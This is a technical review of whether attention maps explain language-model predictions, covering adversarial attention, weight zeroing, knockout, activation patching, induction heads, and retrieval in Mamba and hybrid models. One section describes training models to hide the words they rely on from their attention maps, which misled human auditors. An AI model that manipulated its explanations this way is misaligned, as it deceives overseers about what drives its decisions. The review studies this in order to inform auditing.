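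Another control was to train eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The models produced similar attention weights for short film-review sentences (SST), but for hospital notes without diabetes, the weights varied so much between models that a very different adversarial map seemed unremarkable.

To meet their own first objection, they trained an adversary, a complete second model that copies the original's predictions but uses different weights. For each text, its training loss was

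TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b the original, KL another measure of how far two sets of weights differ, and λ the reward for being different. Such models do exist. On IMDb, an adversary with an average JSD of 0.41 from the original had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. But the weights moved less freely than in the search on single texts, which Wiegreffe and Pinter said had considerably exaggerated how easy they are to manipulate. SST was an exception, where the weights could change almost without limit at no cost.

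A trained adversary is a different model, though, and may use different words, so each map could be faithful to its own model. The adversary therefore doesn't refute the claim that the original model's map explains its predictions, but it does show that accurate predictions are no evidence that a map is faithful.

Their last test gave frozen attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The third row below, from the paper's appendix, gives the F1 scores of the adversaries that supplied the weights for the last row.

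| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
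| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on every task except anemia, where they worked as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the makeup of the anemia data and to the adversary's weights being closer to the original ones on that task.

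IMDb is better evidence for the original weights than diabetes, because the IMDb adversary predicted as well as the original model and its weights were still a poor guide. The contrast in the original weights' favour appears largest on diabetes, at 0.753 against 0.503, but the adversary there had already lost much of its own accuracy.

Even so, the test shows only that the LSTM tends to give large weights to words that would help another model. It doesn't show that the LSTM's own output depended on those words. The weights might also reveal the answer indirectly, because they come from a model that has processed the whole text. They could be larger on positive words whenever the model has classified the review as positive.

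### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not what those states represent about words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one again, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the classifier inputs unlike those it was trained on.

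Removing the hidden state with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but often neither removal changed it much. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of the documents, even though most documents had only a few sentences.

If attention weights rank hidden states by importance, removing the few highest-ranked states should also change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith removed states one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared several orders of removal. Removing states in order of attention weight took fewer removals than a random order. Ranking them by gradient, the rate at which the decision score changes with each weight, often took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the documents where the gradient order took fewer removals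 outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. With the LSTM-like encoders, the decision often didn't change until most of the weights had been removed.

The number of removals fell when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and fell sharply when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches the correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder.

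Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable result for the hidden states without changing any weights. They estimated how much information about the output the states at each attention rank carry. In LSTMs with the older additive attention, higher-ranked states consistently carried more, though the order became unreliable when weights were nearly equal. However, an informative state can still be dispensable if many others carry the same information.

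### Why the predictions barely moved

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed with a line of algebra how this redundancy protects a prediction. The classifier in these models is linear, so applying it to the weighted sum gives the same score as applying it to each hidden state and averaging the results:

score = Σₜ αₜpₜ

where pₜ is the score that the classifier would give if hidden state t had all the weight. Changing the weights from α to α′ can therefore move the score by at most

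(largest p − smallest p) × ½ Σₜ |α′ₜ − αₜ|

If three hidden states have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible attention map gives a result between 1.9 and 2.1. Tutek and Šnajder found nearly this in an ordinary LSTM. In one example sentence, most hidden states alone gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence.

Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On IMDB, this lowered the F1 score only from 88.3 to 87.1 (out of 100), but it made the model depend heavily on its attention weights. Replacing the weights with uniform ones after training now lowered the score by 56.2 points instead of 10.0, and shuffling them lowered it by 43.3 instead of 13.4. Adding LSTM layers to the model without the penalty made it depend less on its weights. With three layers, uniform weights lowered its score by 1.2 points. An attention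 map can explain a prediction only if the model is sensitive to the weights, but this sensitivity isn't sufficient, and Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their penalty makes attention a safe explanation.

The effect of changing the weights also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the tests on tasks that involve two texts. The table shows the changes in points of accuracy or of BLEU, a translation score.

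| Task | Original | Uniform in training and use | Uniform only in use | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| English–German captions (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The second and third columns of results measure different things. A model trained with uniform weights can adapt to them, so its score shows whether the task needs non-uniform attention. Imposing uniform weights after training shows whether the model relies on the weights it learned, which is closer to testing whether those weights explain its output.

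Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast between tasks to the source of the query. When a model classifies a single text, the query is the same vector for every text, so the attention layer works like a gate that scales each hidden state up or down. With two texts, the query comes from the second text. They conclude that attention weights do reflect a model's reasoning in two-text tasks.

The drop in accuracy on SNLI shows only that the weights carry information the model needs, not that the word with the largest weight decided the answer. In the basic model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum over the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. Fixing the weights at 1/n removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give.

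People also judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, the original weights mostly looked sensible and the shuffled ones didn't, yet shuffling only lowered the model's accuracy on the sampled reviews from 91% to 84%. For simple questions about short stories, shuffling lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original maps were plausible in both tasks, but only the second model's accuracy depended heavily on them.

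### Training a model to hide what it uses

A dishonest developer could exploit the gap between a plausible map and a faithful one. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to words that they used. They listed the forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

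The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention weight and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches one. In one task, the model had to judge film reviews, each paired with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden.

They also ran this test on BERT, blocking attention between the review and the unrelated sentence in every layer. Only the summary token, from which BERT makes its prediction, could attend to both. In an ordinary BERT, the review received 59% of the summary token's attention, averaged over heads, and accuracy was 90.8%. After training with the penalty, the review's share was below 0.001% and accuracy was 90.6%. Without the review, accuracy was 50.4%, so the model trained with the penalty must still have been using it.

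Pruthi and colleagues traced how smaller models avoided the penalty. LSTMs moved the forbidden information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the forbidden words' weights to exactly zero, a model that identifies gender from pronouns still got over 99% of cases right. A model without an encoder couldn't move information between words, so it made the forbidden words' vectors longer to compensate for their small weights. With those weights set to zero, its accuracy dropped to about 50%.

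Measuring contributions, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would reveal long vectors but not information that has moved to another position. In a transformer, information may also persist without showing up in later attention maps, because the residual connection lets a position keep what it gathered in an earlier layer.

The manipulation also misled three graduate students, who looked at maps from LSTMs that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, partly from gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original maps, but 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4) as the originals (3.00). Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's got the lowest possible rating, 1.00, because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word.

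The manipulated maps still accurately show what the attention layer mixed, but they are wrong as evidence of where the gender information went or what the prediction depended on, and the maps alone don't reveal this. Ordinary training doesn't include such a penalty, so these results don't show that ordinary maps mislead to the same extent. Still, they mean an auditor can't rely on a map from a developer who has a reason to hide something.

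### The same tests on transformers

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, one layer at a time. Performance fell substantially in all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts, where shuffling had hardly affected LSTMs. Each position in a transformer has its own query, so their comparison of attention to a gate no longer holds. Translation performance fell most when they shuffled the weights in the decoder's first layer or in the attention that connects the two languages.

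The damage from shuffling shows that these models depend on roughly correct attention weights, but it is weaker evidence that large weights mark important words. Many BERT heads put weight on separator tokens. Shuffling moves that weight to ordinary tokens, whose value vectors are longer, so a head that contributed nearly nothing now makes a large contribution. Some of the damage may come from this change rather than from taking weight away from the relevant words.

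*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention maps in pretrained language models with constant maps, which are the same for every input. Replacing all the maps lowered performance by 8% on average and at most 20%. Replacing half of them made no major difference in almost all cases, and BERT-base improved slightly. Models that performed better before the replacement lost more.

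This can be consistent with the shuffling result, because a constant map can preserve patterns a head repeats across inputs, such as attending to the previous token or to a separator, while shuffling destroys them. If the model performs equally well with a constant map, the head's own map can't explain why the model treated this input differently from any other.

Work from 2026 extends these tests to models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, examined articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model to hold on to its context. They added a bonus to the scores of these tokens before the softmax, in all layers and heads:

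weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B), where B is δ for the chosen tokens and 0 for all others

This avoids one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaints, because every later layer computes its own weights from the changed vectors. With δ = 2, average attention to the chosen tokens rose by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. Behaviour didn't change in GPT-2 or in the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

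In a separate experiment, inserting commas at clause boundaries did reduce the loss of prediction quality over 40 to 80 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not because of the attention they receive. The evidence only partly supports this, because they didn't check that the bonus had raised attention at the longer distances where they measured behaviour. Raising attention in all heads at once could also have helped in some and harmed in others, with no net effect. The clearest lesson is that average attention can mislead, since more attention to a group of tokens did not mean that the model made better use of them.

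Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, tested the effect of removing individual items. They used models for five tasks, such as finding the passage that supports an answer and predicting where the next earthquake will occur. In each example, they selected the five items with the largest attention weights and ran the model with all 32 combinations of keeping and removing them. To remove an item, they set its weighted value to zero and left the other weights unchanged. They measured how much each item helped the model towards the correct answer by its Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the combinations.

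The correlation between weight and helpfulness was close to zero in all five tasks, from −0.08 to 0.09. In 44% to 54% of the examples, the item with the largest weight made the prediction worse.

This counts strongly against reading a large weight as a sign of useful evidence, but it bears less on the explanation claim. An item that pushes the model firmly towards a wrong answer has a negative value here, even though the output depends on it. A test of the explanation claim would compare the weights with the size of each effect, whatever its direction. Comparing only the top five items also leaves out the contrast between large and tiny weights, where a correlation would be easiest to find.

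### Changing weights that need not sum to one

To run these tests on a linear layer, an experimenter has to reconstruct the row of weights, choose a new one, and add the difference to the head's output:

Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ

After that, the rest of the model can run as usual. The harder part is choosing the new weights, because most of the tests rely on rows that are positive and sum to one. The three-token example shows what happens when we apply them to plain linear attention:

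| Change to the last row | Softmax weights | Output | Linear weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | (0.33, 0.78) | 1, 2, −1 | (−1, 0) |
| Swap the weights of tokens 2 and 3 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.71 | (1.67, 1.45) | 1, −1, 2 | (5, 3) |
| Uniform, with the same total | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1, 1) | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | (2, 2) |
| Zero token 2 | 0.26, 0, 0.04 | (0.33, 0.07) | 1, 0, −1 | (−1, −2) |
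| Zero token 2, then restore the total | 0.88, 0, 0.12 | (1.12, 0.24) | Impossible | |

Shuffling the attention weights preserves their sum with or without softmax. But without softmax, the output doesn't have to stay close to the value vectors, so shuffling can move it far outside the range the later layers were trained on. A large change in the prediction might then reflect the size of the disturbance rather than the importance of the tokens. Shuffling the positive and negative weights separately would at least keep each token's weight from changing sign.

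Replacing the attention weights with uniform ones requires choosing their total. Keeping the total of 2 from the example gives each of the three tokens a weight of two thirds. But if positive and negative weights nearly cancel, keeping their total would make every uniform weight close to zero, which is nearly the same as switching the head off.

For weights that are positive but have no fixed total, Yu and Ha provide a useful way to separate the two effects. They write the row as its total, m, multiplied by shares that sum to one:

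Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ = m Σⱼ (αⱼ/m)vⱼ

An experimenter can then shuffle the shares while keeping m fixed, or change m while keeping the shares fixed. With signed weights, this does not work when m is near zero.

Zeroing is simpler without softmax because the remaining weights don't need rescaling. In plain linear attention, setting a token's weight to zero for all later queries is the same as subtracting its term, kⱼvⱼᵀ, from the state. Rescaling the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did, may be impossible. Once token 2 is removed, the remaining weights are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, so no rescaling can make them sum to 2.

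Without softmax, an adversarial search needs a different measure of distance between attention maps, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence applies only to positive weights that sum to one. The measure should ignore the overall size of a row because many linear layers rescale the output after reading the state. Otherwise, an adversary could multiply every weight by ten and count the result as a different map.

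If the search must also meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection by using only weights that the layer could produce, linear attention limits it further. The head's output is the query multiplied by the state. In the example, the state [[3, 2], [−2, −1]] is invertible, so (1, 2) is the only query that gives (−1, 0), and with the keys fixed, this query determines the whole row of weights. The same holds for any linear layer without division, including Gated DeltaNet, when its state is invertible. An adversary that changes only the query must therefore change the head's output, apart from a difference in scale that a later step removes. The adversary can still succeed if the later layers turn the new output into the same prediction.

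Under the delta rule, zeroing a token's weight can give a different result from skipping its update. In the text where a new door code replaces an old one under the same key, setting the new code's weight to zero leaves the head with no code, because the layer has already erased the old one. If the layer instead skips the update at the new code, the old code stays in the state and the head returns it. Zeroing changes only the new code's weight in the map, while skipping the update also raises the old code's weight from 0 to 1.

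## Experiments that cut or transplant information inside the model

Changing a head's weights tests what that one head adds, but information may pass through many heads and layers on its way from an input word to the answer. To test a claim about the whole route, researchers block it or send different information along it, then check what happens to the model's output.

### Cutting the link between two positions

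*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces *attention knockout*, a method for tracing how a model recalls facts. To correctly continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the model needs information about Beats Music at the last position, and only attention can bring it there.

Researchers cut a link by setting its attention score to minus infinity in every head of a layer. This has the same effect as setting the link's attention weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to one.

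A cut in one layer may have little effect, because the same information can pass in the next. Geva and colleagues therefore cut several consecutive layers at once, nine of 48 in GPT-2 and five of 28 in GPT-J, and moved this window through the model. They used about 1,200 facts that each model recalled correctly. Cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%.

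These results support claims about which positions information flows from, but much of the information that flows from the subject's position is not in the subject's name. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest for the vector at each subject's last token. In the later layers, nearly half of them were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top items in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related words was much lower for the subject's input vectors, and switching off parts of the model showed that early feed-forward networks had added most of these associations. A dark cell under "Man" in a later layer's attention map may therefore mark the transfer of information that earlier layers added.

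### Copying a vector from one run into another

Knockout removes information, whereas *activation patching* replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one vector with the saved one.
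3. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Check whether the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If the output has changed, the vector carried some information about which landmark the prompt names. The test can detect only differences between the two prompts. Both are English sentences that ask for a location, so patching between them won't reveal the parts of the model that recognise English or a question about place.

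The direction of the copy also matters. Copying a vector from a damaged prompt into a working run tests whether the original vector was *necessary* for the answer. Copying from a working run into a damaged one tests whether the vector is *sufficient* to restore it. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third that produces the answer:

| What the answer requires | Damage A in a working run | Restore A in a damaged run |
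|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The answer fails | No effect |
| Either A or B | No effect | The answer returns |

Trained models contain arrangements like the one in the second row. When researchers disable a head, *backup heads* in later layers may partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A removal experiment alone would greatly underestimate the effect of a component with backups.

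Patching one component at a time has another weakness, because a head's effect may depend on the outputs of other heads. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows how such a dependence can escape detection. Let a and b be the outputs of two heads, both 0 in the normal run, and suppose that the second head normally repeats the first, so b = a. Under one hypothesis, the model's preference for the answer equals b. Under another, it equals b + a(b − a).

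| Experiment | a | b | Prediction of b | Prediction of b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first head's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the second head's output | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Replace both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the joint replacement separates the hypotheses. Single replacements can miss the interaction in this idealised setting because the connection between the heads is linear. If the connection runs through softmax or gated linear attention, single replacements can't completely miss any polynomial interaction. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, they never missed an interaction completely, but in 171 of those runs the expected interaction was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when both outputs changed.

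Kadu and colleagues also tested two connected heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the earlier head altered the measured effect of the later one by a median of only 2.6%. The single-head measurement was therefore a good guide for this pair, though the researchers call the result exploratory.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

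An attention head makes two separate choices, and an attention map shows the outcome of only one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate them by grouping the head's four matrices into pairs. If X holds the vectors that enter the layer, and we ignore biases, the head computes

A = softmax(XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ/√d)

output = A X W_VW_O

The product W_QW_Kᵀ, the *QK circuit*, determines which positions the head attends to. The product W_VW_O, the *OV circuit*, determines what it copies from those positions and how that affects later layers. Changing only the OV circuit leaves the head's attention map the same but can make its output quite different.

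The same separation works for heads without softmax, such as those in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, because their effective weights depend on the queries, keys and gates but not on the values.

The division also explains some odd errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep" to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its OV circuit raises both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came before, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in a one-layer model.

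With a second layer, heads can build on each other's output. The best-known result is the *induction head*, which continues a repeated sequence. In "vintage cars … vintage", it attends from the second "vintage" to "cars" and makes "cars" more likely as the next word. To find the right place, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. That head has already copied information about "vintage" to the position of "cars", so the vector there is roughly the sum of two parts:

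vector at "cars" = "cars" + "the previous token was vintage"

The query at the second "vintage" matches the second part. The induction head then copies the first part, using its OV circuit.

The induction head's map accurately shows where the copied word came from, but not why the head attended to that position. On its own, the earlier head's map seems to show only attention to the previous token. Neither map shows that the earlier head's output helps form the induction head's keys. Elhage and colleagues derived this connection from the weight matrices, then showed that the induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language can't help. They later corrected a software error in their diagram of the connections. Two of the induction heads also turned out to use the output of a head that attends to several preceding tokens.

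### Testing induction heads in larger models

Elhage and colleagues studied tiny models without feed-forward networks. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether heads with the same map pattern matter in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They repeated a string of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. About 3% of Llama's heads gave these tokens an average weight of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

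Next they gave the models tasks with examples in the prompt, such as labelling letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat (X H X H) and "Bar" if they don't. They disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's output with its average over other text. In a second test, they left the heads running and cut only the links that make up the induction pattern. As a control, they disabled random heads in the same layers. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt and 3% of heads affected. Guessing would score 50%.

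| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads disabled | Only the pattern cut | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, pairs of word categories | 99.4 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 97.7 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, pairs of word categories | 99.0 | 94.1 | 86.7 | 98.7 |

The comparison with random heads shows that these heads matter more than others in the same layers. Cutting only the pattern causes much of the damage in Llama, so the cells that looked important in the map were important.

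In InternLM2, cutting a head's links to the right tokens does more harm than disabling the whole head. This is probably because softmax moves the weight from those links to other tokens, so the head adds the wrong information at full strength, while a disabled head adds only its average output.

The test is weaker evidence of how a head chooses among the examples, because the cut removed the links from the final colon, where the model gives its answer, to the labels of all the earlier examples, both right and wrong. Crosbie and Shutova also identified the heads only by their attention maps, without checking the earlier heads that should supply their keys.

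### Tracing why a head attended there

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to trace those causes in a large production model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to describe the vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku as sums of features, then split each query–key score into the contributions of pairs of features. They also calculated how much each head carries from a feature s at one position to a feature t at another in the next layer:

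aₛaₜ (vₛW_VW_Ovₜᵀ) × attention weight

Here aₛ and aₜ are the features' strengths, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. The heat map shows only the last factor.

One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The team's earlier method had shown only that the answer came from the first "Sally". The new analysis found that the heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", as the account of induction heads requires.

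To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the computation of attention maps in between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They needed so many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' maps fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

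When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". If the prompt has "red" instead, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they didn't. They had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". A dark cell linking a colour to "banana" can therefore mean that the two fit together or that they don't, depending on which group the head belongs to.

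Kamath and colleagues list several limits. The method explains scores rather than weights, so someone still has to inspect the competing tokens by hand. The examples ignore the effect of position, although an induction head may need it to choose the most recently mentioned of several aunts. The autoencoders leave part of each vector unexplained, which hid how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The labels for heads are based on a few prompts and may not hold for other text.

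### Cutting links in Mamba

In a model without softmax, an experimenter can unroll the recurrence and set an entry of the effective map to zero, since there is no score to set to minus infinity. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) did this in Mamba and Mamba-2.

However, the cut may not block all of a token's information. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* that the short convolution before the recurrence spreads each token over the next three positions. Cutting the link from a token's own position leaves those copies in place. A large drop after such a cut is still evidence that the link mattered, but if there is no drop, the information may have arrived from a neighbouring position.

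Endy and colleagues used 672 facts that all their main models recalled correctly, and cut the flow of information between positions in nine layers at a time. In every model, cutting the last position off from the subject did the most consistent damage in layers somewhat past the middle, as Geva and colleagues had found in transformers. GPT-2 relied on the rest of the prompt in the earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on it only in later ones.

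Cutting off the first token harmed GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models tested, but barely affected Mamba. Removing an attention sink enlarges all the other weights in a softmax layer, while the same cut in Mamba changes only one term of the sum. The harm to the transformers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were using information from the first token.

In the original Mamba, preventing the last position from reading itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues leave the explanation open. Their result is a reason not to treat every change after a knockout as a measure of the information that the link carried.

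They also sorted Mamba's channels by how fast their memory fades. Cutting the link to the subject in just the slowest-fading third had almost the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in just the fastest-fading third had very little effect. This partly follows from the recurrence, since a fast-fading channel retains little information about the subject by the last position.

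### Heads that gather and heads that look up

A model uses knowledge from training to recall "Apple" for Beats Music, but other tasks require it to find the answer in the prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced this ability to pairs of heads. In a multiple-choice question, a *gather head* collects information from each option at the line break that follows it. An *aggregate head* in a later layer then attends from the last position to these line breaks and retrieves the letter of the correct option.

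They found one such pair of heads in layers 16 and 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. After removing all later layers and all the other heads in those two layers, the model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Also removing either head of the pair lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on tests that depend mostly on knowledge stayed at 39% throughout.

The collapse was so complete partly because pruning had removed the alternatives. In the full model, accuracy at finding an entry in a dictionary of 20 pairs fell only from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

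Bick and colleagues also tested the patterns in the maps directly. They allowed gather heads to read only within each option, and aggregate heads to read only the line breaks. MMLU accuracy stayed the same as in the unmodified models, so these links were enough for the task. The test worked for a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model too, although their effective maps were smoother and spread weight to neighbouring tokens. The smoother heads were also individually weaker:

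| Model | Aggregate heads or channels kept | Share of MMLU score preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (softmax) | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba) | 4 | 86% |

They set the last row of the attention map to zero in nine softmax heads of Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model. This prevents those heads from collecting anything for the answer but leaves their other rows intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. They also trained Mamba-2 layers one by one to imitate Llama's layers. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring a single softmax head in layer 17 raised this to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence, the accuracy lost when individual heads are disabled, to guide the design of hybrids.

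A softmax head can look up an entry only if its query already specifies which entry to find. The softmax layers in a hybrid therefore may not do all of the retrieval, and their maps may not fully explain it.

### The layers that choose what to look up

Zeng and colleagues studied where that query comes from. Each of their prompts lists eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asks for the value of one key. The prompt also includes the beginning of the reply, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". Qwen3.5-9B gets this right at least 99% of the time.

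They first cut the model off after each layer in turn and found that it could not retrieve values until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the *reader*. At the last position, its attention map gives the correct entry a weight of 0.83. Layers 16 to 18, directly before the reader, are Gated DeltaNet layers. When the researchers set the output of these layers to zero, the weight on the correct entry fell to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100%.

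Two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, recovered the answer, although retrieval appeared to have failed when judged from the reader's attention map alone. The model's preference for the correct value over an alternative still fell by about half. In a version of the task that states each value before its key, accuracy fell to 76%.

Zeng and colleagues also transplanted the output of the three linear layers, because the removal results might suggest that these layers are dispensable. They took pairs of prompts that shared a dictionary but asked about different keys, such as "banana" and "ginger". They then copied what the layers had added at the last position of the first prompt into the run on the second. In 99% of pairs, the model answered the first prompt's question, although its input still asked about the other key. Transplanting the output of any other block of linear layers never had this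 effect.

The two results are compatible because the later layers also carry a weaker signal about which key the prompt asks for. This signal is enough when the three layers contribute nothing, but the stronger, transplanted signal overrides it. This is an example of the either-or arrangement, where removing one signal has little effect even though transplanting it changes the output.

Transplanting only one of the three layers never redirected the answer, so a study that tested layers one at a time would have missed their role.

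To identify what the three linear layers supply, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without those layers. With both intact, the correct entry received about 230 times the typical weight of the others. With the altered keys, the ratio was still about 120, but with the altered query it fell to about 4, and the correct entry received the most weight in only about half of the prompts. The linear layers thus mainly determine the reader's query and have little effect on the keys of the dictionary entries.

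The choice of target is already in the layers' recurrent state before the last token arrives. Copying this state from one prompt to the other just before that token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the input the layers receive at the last token redirected none. The reader's softmax attention map has no cell for this state, so it cannot show which earlier tokens supplied the target, though an effective map of layers 16 to 18 might.

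IBM's 7-billion-parameter Granite-4.0-H, whose linear layers are Mamba-2, showed the opposite mismatch between attention map and answer. This model looks up the value in two softmax layers. Transplanting the output of the linear layers before the first softmax layer moved that layer's attention to the other entry, but the answer almost never changed because the second softmax layer still looked up the original key.

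| Intervention | Softmax map | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, remove layers 16–18 | Weight on the correct entry falls from 0.83 to 0.06 | Still correct in 100% of prompts |
| Qwen3.5-9B, transplant their output | Weight of 0.78 on the other prompt's entry | Changes to the other prompt's answer in 99% |
| Granite 7B, transplant before the first lookup layer | Weight of 0.80 on the other prompt's entry | Changes in 3% |
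| Granite 7B, transplant before both lookup layers | Both layers move to the other prompt's entry | Changes in 100% |

We therefore can't conclude from a collapsed map that the model lost the information, or from a redirected map that the answer will change to match. The third and fourth rows also illustrate the problem Kadu and colleagues describe, since the small effect of one transplant doesn't predict the combined effect of two.

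Smaller models have less redundancy. Removing the corresponding linear layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the 1-billion-parameter Granite. All the models also depended on their first linear layers, which preserve the identity of each token. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the first three reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a linear transformation applied to each token separately restored it to 100%. So those layers don't need to move information between positions for this task, even though an effective map would show positions exchanging information.

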